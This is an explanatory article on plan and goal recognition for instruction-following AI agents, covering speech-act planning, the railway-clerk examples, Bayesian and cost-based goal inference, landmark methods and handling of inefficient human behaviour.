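# Following Instructions by Recognizing the Plan Behind Them

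## What it means to treat an instruction as part of a plan

Plan recognition is a field of artificial intelligence that studies how to infer what people are trying to do from what they do and say. Research under that name goes back to the 1970s, and one of its first uses was to explain how a listener gets from a speaker's words to what the speaker wants. An AI agent faces the same problem whenever a person types an instruction, because an ordinary instruction leaves out most of what the person has in mind.

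Suppose an office worker writes to a software agent, "Print twelve copies of the budget for the two o'clock meeting." The agent can see that the usual printer has jammed, that another one down the hall works, and that the calendar lists fifteen people for the meeting. On a literal reading, the agent follows the words and infers no further goal, so it sends twelve copies to the usual printer, where they won't print until somebody clears the jam. On a plan-based reading, the agent treats the sentence as evidence of the worker's goal, which is presumably for people to have the budget in front of them at two. So it uses the printer down the hall and tells the worker. It is harder to decide how many copies to print. Three people may have accepted the invitation after the worker counted, in which case fifteen copies would be better, or three of the fifteen may be outside contractors who should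 not see the budget.

The worker is the *instruction giver*, the person whose instruction the agent is following. A *goal* is the state of the world that the instruction giver wants to bring about. A *plan* is the steps by which the instruction giver expects to reach the goal, including the agent's own steps. In this example, the plan is to print the budget, fetch the copies and hand them out, and the worker has asked the agent only to do the printing.

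CLAIR Lab's *PAIR tutorial slides AAAI 2026* (2026) include an early definition of plan recognition, given by Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson in 1978. In that definition, the recognizer takes in a sequence of actions, infers the actor's goal, and works out how each action serves that goal through subgoals. Researchers later noticed that they had been using one name for several problems. Activity recognition uses noisy sensor readings to work out what a person is doing. Goal recognition infers only the goal, while plan recognition in the strict sense also recovers the steps. An agent often needs the steps. If it knows only that everyone should have the budget by two, it cannot tell whether the worker plans to collect the paper or expects it to be delivered.

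### Keyhole, intended and deceptive recognition

How much an observer can infer from an action depends on whether the actor wants it to be understood. In a chapter that develops a formal theory of plan recognition, Kautz (1997) divides the problems into keyhole and intended recognition, terms he credits to Cohen, Perrault and Allen. In *keyhole recognition*, the observer watches somebody who acts as if unobserved. In *intended recognition*, the actor wants the observer to understand the plan and chooses actions accordingly, as a speaker normally does.

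*Deceptive recognition* concerns an actor who wants the observer to reach a wrong conclusion, or none. The closest established work is on security. *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2014) treats adversarial settings as a key application of the field. As the title suggests, an adversary can still be a keyhole case, because a thief who merely hopes that nobody is looking leaves reliable evidence. But if the thief stages an innocent errand for the cameras, an observer who takes it at face value will infer the false goal that the thief wanted them to infer.

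Interpreting an instruction is normally a case of intended recognition. The worker chose the words with some idea of how the agent would interpret them, so omissions are evidence too. If the worker had wanted the copies stapled and doubted that the agent would guess it, the worker would probably have written "stapled". Drawing on the calendar is keyhole recognition, because nobody filled it in to tell the agent how many budgets to print. Most real assistants will use both kinds of evidence, and they should give a calendar entry less weight than a sentence addressed to them.

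### From Grice's account of meaning to planning programs

The idea that understanding a speaker means recognizing an intention comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) began with sentences such as "Those spots mean measles." Nobody can say this and sensibly add that the patient did not have measles, because the spots are a symptom of measles whatever anyone intends. What a person means by an utterance, however, depends on the person's intentions. The teaching notes *Grice on Meaning* list three that Grice's final account requires of a speaker: that the audience believe something, that the audience recognize this intention, and that the audience form the belief by recognizing it.

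A variant of one of Grice's examples shows why the recognition matters. A man wants a greedy visitor to leave, so he throws a coin out of the window, and the visitor runs after it. The man gets what he wants, but he has not told the visitor to go. That would have required the visitor to recognize that the man intended him to leave.

In the late 1970s a group of researchers, most of them in Toronto, turned this philosophy into something a computer could run. Planning programs of the time represented an action by its preconditions (what must be true before it) and its effects (what becomes true after it). Given a goal, a program looked for an action that would achieve it, then for actions that would make that action's preconditions true, and so on back to the current state of the world. In *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, Cohen and Perrault (1979) represented requesting and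 informing in the same way, but with effects on what the hearer believes and wants.

*Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (Perrault, Allen and Cohen, 1978) describes a program called OSCAR, which stands outside a closed door with its user inside the room. To get in, OSCAR plans to ask the user to open the door. If it believes that the door needs a key and that the user does not know where the key is, it plans to include the location: "Please open the door. The key is in the closet." In the paper's definition, the request only leads the hearer to believe that the speaker wants the door open, and the hearer still decides whether to open it.

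Recognition runs this process in the other direction. If speakers build utterances by planning backward from their goals, a hearer can start from the utterance and reason forward to the goals that would have produced it. In 1980 Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, wrote down the rules for doing so. Each rule for constructing a plan has a mirror image for inferring one:

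- If a person wants an action done, it is plausible that the person wants its effects.
- If a person wants something to be true, and it is a precondition of some action, it is plausible that the person wants that action done.
- If a person wants something done that is a part of some larger action, it is plausible that the person wants the larger action done.

The rules are only plausible. Several may apply at once and give different results, so the program also needs a way to rate them.

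### The clerk at the train station

The group's favorite test case was the information booth at a railway station. In one of the 1978 examples a traveler asks, "When does the next train to Montreal leave?" and the clerk answers, "At 6:15 at Gate 7." The traveler asked only for a time. Perrault and colleagues offer the exchange as evidence that the clerk knows the traveler's plan, and the inference rules from 1980 make it possible to trace how the clerk gets there:

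1. The clerk hears a question. The theory treats a question as a request to inform, in this case to inform the traveler of a departure time.
2. The effect of informing people of something is that they know it. So the traveler plausibly wants to know the departure time.
3. Knowing the time is a precondition of being at the train when it leaves. So the traveler plausibly wants to go to the train.
4. Going to the train at departure time is part of boarding it. The clerk expects people at the booth to want one of two things, to board a departing train or to meet an arriving one, so the chain has reached a goal that the clerk was already expecting.
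5. The clerk now goes through the boarding plan from the traveler's side and looks for obstacles, meaning anything that would stop the traveler from carrying it out. One is the unknown departure time, which the traveler has pointed out. Another is the gate, which the traveler needs to know and probably does not.
6. The clerk adopts the traveler's goal and removes both obstacles with one answer.

A clerk who follows the plan may also give a reply that doesn't answer the question as worded. If no train is left today, "There won't be one until tomorrow" is the right reply, even though it gives no time. The paper gives a sharper example, in which a driver asks where the nearest service station is. "Two blocks east" may be accurate, but it would mislead the driver if the station is closed. "It's closed" is more useful, and only a hearer who has worked out why the driver is asking would think of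 saying it.

The method also works on very short utterances. "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" has no verb and leaves out what the traveler wants to know. The clerk considers whether 3:15 is an arrival or a departure time. The station is in Toronto, and only departing trains have a destination other than Toronto, so the clerk infers that the traveler wants to board. The traveler evidently knows the time already, so the clerk gives the place by saying, "Gate 8."

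Sometimes the clerk cannot settle on one plan. "When is the Windsor train?" could be asked by someone traveling to Windsor or by someone meeting a train from there. The clerk then pauses the inference, plans a question of its own ("The train to Windsor?"), and resumes once the traveler says yes.

These dialogues are invented, but Litman and Allen analyzed a similar real one, from a booth in Toronto, in *A Plan Recognition Model for Clarification Subdialogues* (1984). A passenger said, "The eight-fifty to Montreal?" and the clerk answered that it was at gate seven. Litman and Allen's program represents boarding a train as buying a ticket, going to the departure point by the departure time and getting on, and it requires that the train leave from Toronto. Meeting a train requires that the train arrive in Toronto. Because this train arrives in Montreal, the program drops the meeting plan and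 keeps the boarding plan, as the clerk evidently did.

The passenger then asked, "Where is it?" The clerk had correctly identified the passenger's plan and the obstacle to it, but had said too little, because a gate number helps only someone who knows the station. In Litman and Allen's model, a person counts as knowing the gate only if the description is informative enough to carry out the plan. Small failures like this are typical, because one can recognize a person's plan without knowing how much of it they can already manage.

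Perrault and Allen implemented their recognizer, had it simulate a railway clerk, and reported that it handled every example in their paper. The researchers chose those examples, so the result doesn't show how often the recognizer would misunderstand real travelers. The station is also close to the easiest possible setting, because visitors to the booth want one of two things, and a clerk who guesses wrong only mentions a gate unnecessarily. Perrault and colleagues acknowledged that their work was restricted to short conversations in which two parties cooperate on a single goal.

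### What a speaker means and what a hearer guesses

Taking over a step in someone's plan is riskier than volunteering information. Suppose a customer in a food store asks, "Where are the steaks?" and the clerk replies, "How many do you want?" Perrault and Allen point out that the clerk must have inferred that the customer wants steaks and then decided to get them. This could happen even if the customer had intended to pick them out in person. The clerk is right about the goal but has taken over a step the customer may have wanted to keep.

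Perrault and Allen distinguish a hearer's belief that the speaker wants something from the belief that the speaker wants the hearer to recognize that wish. As in the coin example, the utterance becomes a request only when the hearer recognizes the wish and the speaker intended that recognition. If somebody asks, "Can you tell me the secret?", the hearer may take it as a yes-or-no question, guess that the speaker would like to know the secret, and kindly tell it. Or the hearer may see that the speaker meant the question as a request. The hearer tells the secret in both cases, but in the first does so on their own initiative.

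Their program treats an inference as intended where it can, but not when several incompatible inferences are possible at that level, because a speaker could not have relied on the hearer to pick the right one. This rule seems sensible for instructions too. The office worker could count on almost anyone to switch to a working printer but could not count on anyone to change "twelve" to fifteen, so an agent that does so is acting on its own guess.

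The model has two gaps that matter for instruction following. First, Perrault and Allen represent beliefs and wants but deliberately leave out obligations. Their rules can be used to infer that the customer wants steaks, but not whether the clerk is allowed to reach into the cabinet. Second, the model is too insensitive to wording. "Can you reach the salt?" usually conveys a request and "Are you able to reach the salt?" usually does not, though both ask about the same ability. Perrault and Allen concede that their rules do not distinguish the two and that a fix would probably have to take syntax into account.

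At the other extreme, a speaker may give no command. In *Recognizing Intended Meaning and Speakers' Plans*, Israel and Sidner (1981) observe that people often just state a goal and expect a response that meets it. For example, someone who took "We need the budget at two" literally would find no instruction to carry out.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Perrault and Allen's program chooses among plans by rating them. It lowers a plan's rating if the preconditions of its actions are false, or if the effects of a pending action are already true. When several incompatible inferences start from one point, it divides the rating among them. Expectations also affect the choice. If an interviewer asks each job candidate, "Can you write a sort/merge?", the candidates should answer rather than start programming, because a question about skills fits the occasion much better than a request.

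Ratings of this kind behave a little like probabilities, and later work mostly uses probabilities outright. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which for goals reads:

P(goal | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the *prior*, how likely the goal was before the agent saw the evidence. P(evidence | goal) is the *likelihood*, how probable the evidence would be if the person had that goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent multiplies prior by likelihood for every goal on its list, called the *candidate set*, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one. Each result is a *posterior*, the probability of that goal given the evidence.

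Suppose a clerk hears "When is the Windsor train?" and 70 percent of the people who ask about trains want to board one, while 30 percent want to meet one. Suppose also that people in both groups would use this sentence half the time. The products are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for boarding and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for meeting. Dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives the same 70 percent and 30 percent as before. The clerk in the 1978 dialogue had to ask because the sentence gave no evidence for one goal over the other.

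Now suppose the person is carrying a large suitcase, as do 60 percent of people boarding trains and 10 percent of people meeting them, regardless of the words they use. The products become 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the posterior for boarding rises to 0.42 / 0.45, or about 93 percent. The suitcase is keyhole evidence because people don't pack to inform a clerk, and here it is stronger evidence than the words.

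The hard part is finding the likelihoods. Planning-based scoring gets them by comparing the person's actions with a good plan for each goal, and language-guided inverse planning also takes the person's words into account in this comparison.

### Intent alignment and the cost of a confident guess

Plan recognition is connected to AI safety through the idea of *intent alignment*. In 2018, Paul Christiano defined an intent-aligned system as one that is "trying to do what we want it to do," a definition he repeated in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) similarly calls for agents that act according to the user's intentions, and adds that they must understand those intentions to do so.

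The two definitions differ on an agent that means well but guesses wrong. An agent that sincerely tries to help but hands the budget to three contractors has failed under the other definition, but it is still intent aligned in Christiano's sense, because he treats understanding what people want as a separate problem from trying to do it. Plan recognition helps an agent understand what people want, but it cannot make the agent try to help, since a swindler also needs to be good at recognizing plans.

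Christiano's wording also covers only what people want *the system to do*, which is narrower than what they want. The customer in the food store wanted steaks, but may not have wanted the clerk to fetch them.

Suppose the agent considers two possible goals behind the budget instruction: a copy for everyone on the calendar, or a copy for each of the twelve staff members and none for the contractors. It starts at 80 percent for "everyone" and 20 percent for "staff only", because everyone gets a copy at most meetings. A worker who means staff only will almost always write "twelve", say 95 percent of the time. A worker who means everyone will write "twelve" only by mistake, say 5 percent of the time. Multiplying these rates by the starting probabilities gives 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for "staff only" and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for "everyone", so the probability of "staff only" rises from 20 percent to about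 83 percent. The agent prints twelve copies, having inferred a reason for the number that the worker never gave.

If the agent instead assumes that workers miscount 30 percent of the time, the product for "everyone" rises to 0.24, and the probability of that goal rises to about 56 percent. An agent that acts on the likelier goal now prints fifteen. Its action changes only because it assumes the worker is more careless, since the worker, the sentence and the calendar are the same as before.

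An agent needs some tolerance for error to correct a badly worded instruction, because otherwise it will follow every typo literally. But the same tolerance can lead it to disregard words the person chose carefully, and to report a probability that makes the decision look justified. Whether plan recognition helps agents do what people want depends on how often each case occurs and whether the agent can tell them apart.

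## Listing possible goals and scoring them against what the person does

To use Bayes' rule, an agent needs a candidate set and a likelihood for each goal in it. The station example assumed both, but an agent that watches somebody cook dinner or process invoices needs a way to produce them. Researchers have mostly supplied them either by writing down the plans that people follow, or by writing down what each action does and having a planning program work out the plans. Most of this work concerns keyhole recognition, so the evidence is actions rather than words.

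### Writing the plans down

A *plan library* lists the ways people reach each goal. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, note that researchers widely credit Kautz and Allen with formalizing plan recognition in their 1986 paper *Generalized Plan Recognition*. Kautz and Allen arranged actions in a hierarchy, where each entry records that one action is a kind of another or a step in a larger one. The recognizer starts from an observed step and works up to the actions at the top, which people do for their own sake.

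Suppose an office agent's library has three top-level actions, all of which involve printing the budget. Holding a meeting also involves handing out copies, filing the accounts involves putting the pages in a binder, and reporting to the auditor involves mailing them. When the worker prints the budget, all three actions fit. If the worker then puts the pages in a binder, filing the accounts explains both steps. The worker could be both preparing a meeting and filing something, but Kautz and Allen's method prefers the explanation with the fewest top-level actions.

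These inferences hold only if the library is complete, as Kautz and Allen assumed. It must contain every way of doing each action, and everything the person does must serve some top-level action in it. Without this assumption, the agent couldn't conclude from the printing that the worker is doing one of the three things, because the worker might instead want to proofread the budget on the train home. The assumption makes recognition a kind of deduction, but the agent will misread a worker whose goal isn't listed, and the planning methods below have the same problem. Kautz and Allen's method also can't choose between two explanations that use the same number of top-level actions, and probabilistic versions soon followed.

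Plan libraries are laborious to build. Masters and Sardina note that the number of routes between two points in a city is potentially infinite, so nobody can list them all. Large hierarchies are also hard to search. Albrecht and Stone (2018) observe in their survey of the wider field, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, that the number of possible plans often grows exponentially. People also often pursue two goals at once. A worker who needs twelve copies for a meeting and one for the auditor will print thirteen, a step that belongs to neither plan as written.

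One advantage of a library is that it can record what people actually do. If everyone in the office prints a test page first, the library can include that step, whereas a program that looks for efficient plans will never produce it. Researchers still work on this approach, and *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) presents a related method that assigns probabilities to the plans in a task hierarchy.

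### Letting a planner work the plans out

In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the plan library with an ordinary planning program, which constructs plans for each possible goal as needed. Their recognizer receives the starting state, a list of those goals, and a model of the domain that gives each action's preconditions and effects. Each action has a cost, by default 1, so the lowest-cost plan is normally the shortest.

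Their 2009 rule keeps a goal if at least one optimal plan for reaching it contains the observed actions in the observed order. The plan may include other actions in between, since the observer may have missed some. In one example, a person starts in Room A of a building and may be heading for Room C, I or K. The observer sees the person go from A to B and later from F to G. At least one shortest route to I includes both moves, as does at least one to K, but no shortest route to C does, so the rule drops C and keeps I and K.

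In another example, a person unstacks lettered blocks and restacks them into a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes 14 moves from the starting pile. The observer sees the person lift T off A, lift R off E, and later pick T up from the table. Only "tray" can be built in 14 moves that include these three. Picking T up again is unnecessary for "year", which has no T, and for "yeast", where T stays on the table at the bottom of the tower.

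A planner can't take observations as input, so Ramírez and Geffner translate them into goals. They add a marker to the model for each observed action. The marker becomes true only when the person performs that action after the previous observed one. The planner then finds an optimal plan for "tray" and an optimal plan for "tray with all markers true". If the two plans are equally good, "tray" stays on the list.

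The planner replaces the list of plans, but somebody still has to write the list of goals. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) shows that a program can convert a plan library into a domain model, so in other respects the newer formulation covers the older one.

The 2009 rule is too strict for people, because one wasted step can rule out every goal on the list. It also treats all the goals it doesn't rule out equally.

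### From plan costs to probabilities

A year later Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the strict rule with a likelihood. Write O for the observed actions. For each goal G, the planner now solves two problems:

- c(G, O) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains the observed actions in order.
- c(G, not O) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not, because it omits or reorders at least one of them.

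The score depends on the difference:

Δ(G) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

If Δ is large, a person who wanted G acted in a way that took much more effort than necessary. If Δ is negative, acting differently would have taken them more effort.

Subtracting matters because a nearby goal always has a short plan. Suppose a worker walks past the kitchen to the printer. Walking to the printer and then back to the kitchen for coffee is shorter than walking to the printer and then on to reception for a parcel, so a recognizer that used only c(G, O) would select coffee. But a worker who wanted coffee would have turned into the kitchen. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* gives an abstract example with the same structure and also favors the goal that makes the observations less surprising.

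To get from costs to probabilities, Ramírez and Geffner assume that the probability of acting in a given way falls exponentially with its cost, a form known as a Boltzmann distribution:

P(O | G) = k × exp(−β × c(G, O))

P(not O | G) = k × exp(−β × c(G, not O))

Here β is a positive number, the *rationality parameter*, which sets how strongly the person prefers cheaper plans. The person either acts as observed or does not, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and this fixes k. Substituting it gives:

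P(O | G) = exp(−β × c(G, O)) / [exp(−β × c(G, O)) + exp(−β × c(G, not O))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(−β × c(G, O)) leaves:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ(G)))

Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the goal's prior:

P(G | O) ∝ P(G) / (1 + exp(β × Δ(G)))

A goal with Δ = 0 has a likelihood of 1/2. If every plan for a goal contains the observed actions, the cost of avoiding them is infinite and the likelihood is 1.

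The new score can separate goals that the 2009 rule treats alike. Suppose a walker who can move only horizontally or vertically takes a first step upward. Goal M lies straight above, L lies above and to the left, and R lies above and to the right. A shortest route to each goal can begin with a step up, so the 2009 rule keeps all three. A shortest route to L or R could also begin with a sideways step, so Δ is 0 for both. Any route to M that avoids the first step up is at least two moves longer than the shortest route, so Δ is −2. With β = 1 and equal priors, M has a probability of 47 percent, and L and R have about 27 percent each.

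The derivation approximates P(O | G), which strictly should be the sum of the probabilities of all plans for G that contain the observed actions. Ramírez and Geffner count only the best such plan. In their example, a goal has four plans of equal cost, only one of which fits the observations. Adding up plans gives a likelihood of one quarter, but the formula gives one half because it compares only the best plan that fits with the best plan that doesn't, and their costs are equal.

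They consider this reasonable when plans that take little effort are much more likely than plans that take a lot, and ties are rare. Ties are probably common in office work, where it seldom matters which of two files a person opens first. The 2026 hierarchical framework does sum over plans, but the sums are too large to compute exactly, so it also has to approximate, though at a different step.

### A walk across a grid

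Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the method with a walker on an 11-by-11 grid. The walker starts in the middle of the bottom row and may be heading for any of six cells, A to F. A horizontal or vertical move has length 1 and a diagonal move has length √2, or about 1.41. The walker eventually reaches E, but not by a shortest path, and the 2009 rule would have eliminated all six goals.

After the sixth step, the shortest route to A that includes the steps so far has length 7 + 3√2, about 11.24. The shortest route that doesn't include them has length 1 + 5√2, about 8.07. The difference, Δ(A), is about 3.17, which means a walker bound for A has wasted more than three moves. For C the difference is 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83.

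With β = 1, the likelihood of the observed steps is 1 / (1 + exp(3.17)), or about 0.040, for A and 1 / (1 + exp(0.83)), or about 0.304, for C. If the priors are equal, C is about 7.6 times as likely as A. Other values of β give different ratios:

| β | Likelihood for A | Likelihood for C | C compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the limit) | 0.500 | 0.500 | equally likely |
| 0.5 | 0.170 | 0.398 | 2.3 times as likely |
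| 1 | 0.040 | 0.304 | 7.6 times as likely |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.160 | 91 times as likely |

As β approaches zero, cost stops affecting the scores and the walk provides no evidence about the goal. At high values, even a small detour is strong evidence against a goal. Masters and Sardina describe β as modulating the assumption that the person responds to *the same costs* as the observer. A low value may therefore be right both for a careless person and for a careful one who avoids stairs or likes the longer route through the park, so β doesn't distinguish between them.

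When all priors are equal, β has no effect on the order of the goals, because a smaller Δ always means a higher likelihood, but β can change the order when the priors differ. Suppose A and C are the only goals, and people head for A ten times as often as for C. After six steps, the agent still favors A by 57 percent to 43 at β = 1, but is 90 percent sure of C at β = 2. So β also sets how much weight a few observed actions get relative to what people usually do.

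The walker was going to E, not to either of those places. In Ramírez and Geffner's results, A, B and C are the most probable goals until step 3, C and D are the most probable after step 7, and E alone is the most probable only after step 11. This isn't an error in the calculation, because the early steps were poor evidence for E. But an agent that intervened at step 6 would have helped with the wrong goal.

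### Results on test problems

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 method in six domains. Three were versions of standard planning problems: spelling one of 20 words with blocks, carrying keys through a grid with locked cells, and delivering packages by truck and plane. They adapted the other three from published plan libraries. In these, the recognizer had to identify a hacker's attack on a set of servers, a student's activity from movements around a campus, or the meal somebody was preparing. In each problem, a planner produced a plan for a hidden goal, and the recognizer received between 10 and 100 percent of the plan's actions.

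With a planner that always finds an optimal plan, the hidden goal was among the top-scoring goals in every problem where at least half of the actions were visible. When only a tenth were visible, it was among them in 75 to 100 percent of problems, depending on the domain. Ties make these results less impressive. In the word problem with a tenth of the actions visible, an average of six of the 20 words tied for first place.

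The method was also slow. Each word problem required 40 plans, two for each word, and took 20 to 35 minutes. A planner that stops at the first plan it finds took under a minute, but it was less accurate. The right word was never among its top scorers when a tenth of the actions were visible, and was among them only 73 percent of the time when all were visible. Ramírez and Geffner's claim that this planner does not lag far behind in quality is fair for the hacker and kitchen problems but not for the word problems.

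Two features of the tests limit what they can show about people. First, all goals had equal priors and the researchers counted only whether the hidden goal ranked first, so β did not affect the results. The results are evidence that the method ranks goals well, but not that a goal it gives an 80 percent probability is correct 80 percent of the time. Second, planning programs stood in for people, and in four of the domains they followed optimal plans, as the method assumes. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) states the underlying assumption that actions count as evidence for a goal when they fit a near-optimal plan for it. Real people are less efficient, and the formula can give wrong results when they are.

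The original version also requires that actions have predictable effects and that both parties know the starting state. Ramírez and Geffner relaxed these conditions a year later, in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, to allow for chance and for facts the person cannot see. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still uses the same basic method, modeling an observer with two plan costs per goal and a Boltzmann distribution.

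Masters and Sardina replace c(G, not O) with the cost of the cheapest plan for G, with or without the observed actions, which the planner has to compute only once per goal. This takes less than half the time and gives the same result unless every cheapest plan contains the observed actions, as with goal M above.

For people moving through a space, they also prove that the ranking depends only on where a person started and where the person is now. The distance already walked is the same for every destination, so it doesn't affect the comparison. In their airport example, this means security staff don't need to track a traveler who wanders off for coffee and a newspaper. But if a traveler walks to a gate, lingers there and returns to the entrance, the ranking goes back to what it was at the start, whereas a human guard would probably remember the visit to the gate.

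### Counting landmarks

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) presents a method that doesn't run a planner during recognition. It uses *landmarks*, facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. If the only way to get a box to an airport is by truck, "the box is in the truck" is a landmark for every goal that needs the box at the airport. A program extracts the landmarks for each candidate goal from the domain model, then counts how many the observed actions have achieved.

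Their worked example again uses lettered blocks, with RED, BED and SAD as the possible words. The observer sees the person lift E off A and put it on D. RED has four parts, and the program works out how much of each is complete:

- Nothing is on top of R: 1 landmark of 1.
- E is on D: 3 of 3.
- R is on E: 1 of 3.
- D is on the table: 1 of 3.

The average is about two thirds. The same calculation gives 0.54 for BED and 0.58 for SAD, so RED wins, correctly but narrowly.

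A variant gives more weight to landmarks that few candidates share. A landmark counts fully if it belongs to only one word, and a third if it belongs to all three. RED's lead is then clearer, with a score of 0.58 against 0.44 for SAD and 0.42 for BED. Both versions give RED undeserved credit for at least three landmarks that were true before anybody touched a block. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited*, found that leaving such landmarks out improves recognition.

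Across 15 domains, Pereira and colleagues' landmark scores never took more than a second to compute, while the 2010 method took up to about 1,200 seconds. The landmark scores were often more accurate as well on these larger problems. In a domain about moving cars by ferry, the 2010 method included the right goal in its answer 89 percent of the time when given a tenth of the actions, but only 50 percent of the time when given all of them. Landmark counting was right every time when given all the actions. The 20-minute time limit probably caused the 2010 method's drop in accuracy, since its average running time rose from about 250 seconds to over 1,000.

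Landmark counting does badly when the observer sees few actions, because one or two actions may include no landmark. With a tenth of the actions visible in the blocks domain, the top-scoring word was right only 40 percent of the time. Pereira and colleagues can raise this to 86 percent by accepting every word that scores close to the top, but they then accept about nine words out of 20.

Even these figures may be too high. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard test problems come from a narrow family of planners and contain only one plan per goal. They generated five plans for each goal and ran the landmark recognizer on all of them. In one blocks problem with half the actions visible, it identified the goal from only one of the five plans.

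They also measured precision, the share of the recognizer's chosen goals that were correct. With a tenth of the actions visible, precision was 81 percent without a consistency requirement and 13 percent when the recognizer had to be right on all five plans. With every action visible, the two figures were 95 and 93 percent. So a recognizer that looks reliable may depend on people doing a task in one particular way.

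### Which method suits which job

A library suits settings such as the station booth, where people want only a few things and go about them in familiar ways. It also suits cases where habit matters more than efficiency. A domain model with a planner is better when goals combine freely, as when a worker may be preparing any mix of documents for any mix of people. The designer then describes each action once, and the planner works out the combinations.

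Landmark counting suits an agent that must answer while the person is still acting and can see most of what the person does. It remains a standard baseline, and *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models against it. But in this form, its scores are not probabilities. The scores for RED, BED and SAD add up to 1.78, and RED's score of two thirds does not mean there is a two-in-three chance that RED is the goal. An agent that must weigh the probability of a goal against the harm of a wrong guess needs a posterior, which the 2010 method provides.

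Landmark counting also has trouble when one goal is part of another, as everyday office goals often are. If the candidates are "open the budget" and "open the budget and print it", the first is complete as soon as the file is open, so it scores higher even if the worker is on the way to the printer. Pereira and colleagues prove that the right goal always ranks first, possibly tied, when every action is visible, but their proof excludes such pairs.

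Pereira and colleagues combined the methods by using landmarks to shorten the list of goals before calling the planner. In the ferry domain with every action visible, this cut the 2010 method's average time from over 1,000 seconds to 46 and raised its accuracy from 50 percent to 100. In the blocks domain with half of the actions visible, the same filter lowered accuracy from 84 percent to 52 because it sometimes discarded the right word.

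When an agent has just received an instruction, the person has usually taken only a few steps of the plan. Landmarks are least informative at that point, so the agent would probably do better to compare plan costs for every goal on its list, provided the list is short enough for the planner to finish while the answer is still useful.

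## When the person acts inefficiently or on mistaken beliefs

People wander, forget things, stop thinking too early and rely on false beliefs, so they often depart from the efficient plans that planning-based recognition assumes. A low value of the rationality parameter β allows for some of this, but an agent cannot use β alone to distinguish a person who is wandering from one who is walking briskly to the wrong building, and it should respond to them differently. Researchers call a mismatch between the agent's model of a person and the actual person *misspecification*.

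### Wasted effort can make the agent more confident

*Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) shows that when a person wanders, the standard scoring formula often raises the probability of the leading goal, although an observer should become less sure of where the person is going. In its example, a walker on a grid with three possible goals follows a shortest route toward the first goal, reaches a certain cell, and then walks in loops that keep returning to that cell. With β = 0.1, the first goal has a probability of 0.420 on the first visit to the cell, 0.466 on the second and 0.482 by the tenth. The loops are no evidence about the destination, because they add the same distance to all three routes.

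The cause is the 1 in the denominator of the likelihood, 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ)). Suppose two goals have equal priors, β is 1, and the steps so far give Δ = 0 for goal A and Δ = 2 for goal B. The likelihoods are 0.5 and about 0.119, so A's probability is 81 percent. The person then walks in a circle for four moves, which adds 4 to Δ for both goals. The likelihoods drop to about 0.018 and 0.0025. A's likelihood has shrunk by a factor of 28 and B's by a factor of 48, so A's probability rises to 88 percent.

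When a goal fits well, exp(β × Δ) is close to 1, so the extra 1 roughly doubles the denominator. When a goal fits badly, the extra 1 hardly matters. The extra 1 therefore reduces the best goal's likelihood by a larger factor than the others', but this difference shrinks as waste accumulates. Masters and Sardina prove that the leading goal's probability rises whenever behavior becomes more wasteful by the same amount for every goal. If they drop the 1, making each likelihood proportional to exp(−β × Δ), the first goal has a probability of 0.482 on every visit.

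Dropping the 1 stops the probability from rising but doesn't lower it, and it doesn't help with a walker who zigzags. In a second example, with β = 1, the standard formula gives the first goal a probability of 0.97, then the third goal 0.98, and some steps later the first goal 0.995. An agent that acted whenever a probability passed 0.95 would have acted for the first goal, switched to the third and then switched back.

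### Lowering confidence as waste accumulates

To correct this, the agent has to recognize waste without knowing the goal. Masters and Sardina describe a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes wastes time if the cook wants eggs, but is efficient if the cook wants boiled potatoes. Heating the oven doesn't help with any of the three dishes, so it counts as wasteful whichever one the cook wants, although it would make sense for a dish not on the list, such as a cake.

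Their *rationality measure* puts a number on this. For each goal, the agent divides the cost of the cheapest plan by the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and it keeps the highest result:

rationality measure = max over G of c(G) / c(G, O)

The measure is 1 if the person has acted efficiently for at least one goal, and it falls toward zero as the person wastes effort on all of them. The agent then raises the measure to a power γ, uses the result as β, and leaves out the troublesome 1:

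P(G | O) ∝ P(G) × exp(−β × Δ(G)), where β = (rationality measure)^γ

A higher γ makes confidence drop faster. With γ = 2, the first goal in the looping example starts with a probability of 0.984. By the second visit, the best route through the observed steps is about two and a half times as long as a direct one, β has fallen to 0.165, and the first goal's probability is 0.575. By the tenth visit, the route is about 14 times as long and the probability is 0.338, barely above the chance level of one third. At the end of the zigzag, the probabilities of the most and least likely goals differ by 0.07, compared with almost 0.6 under the standard formula. If the priors are unequal, the probabilities fall back toward them.

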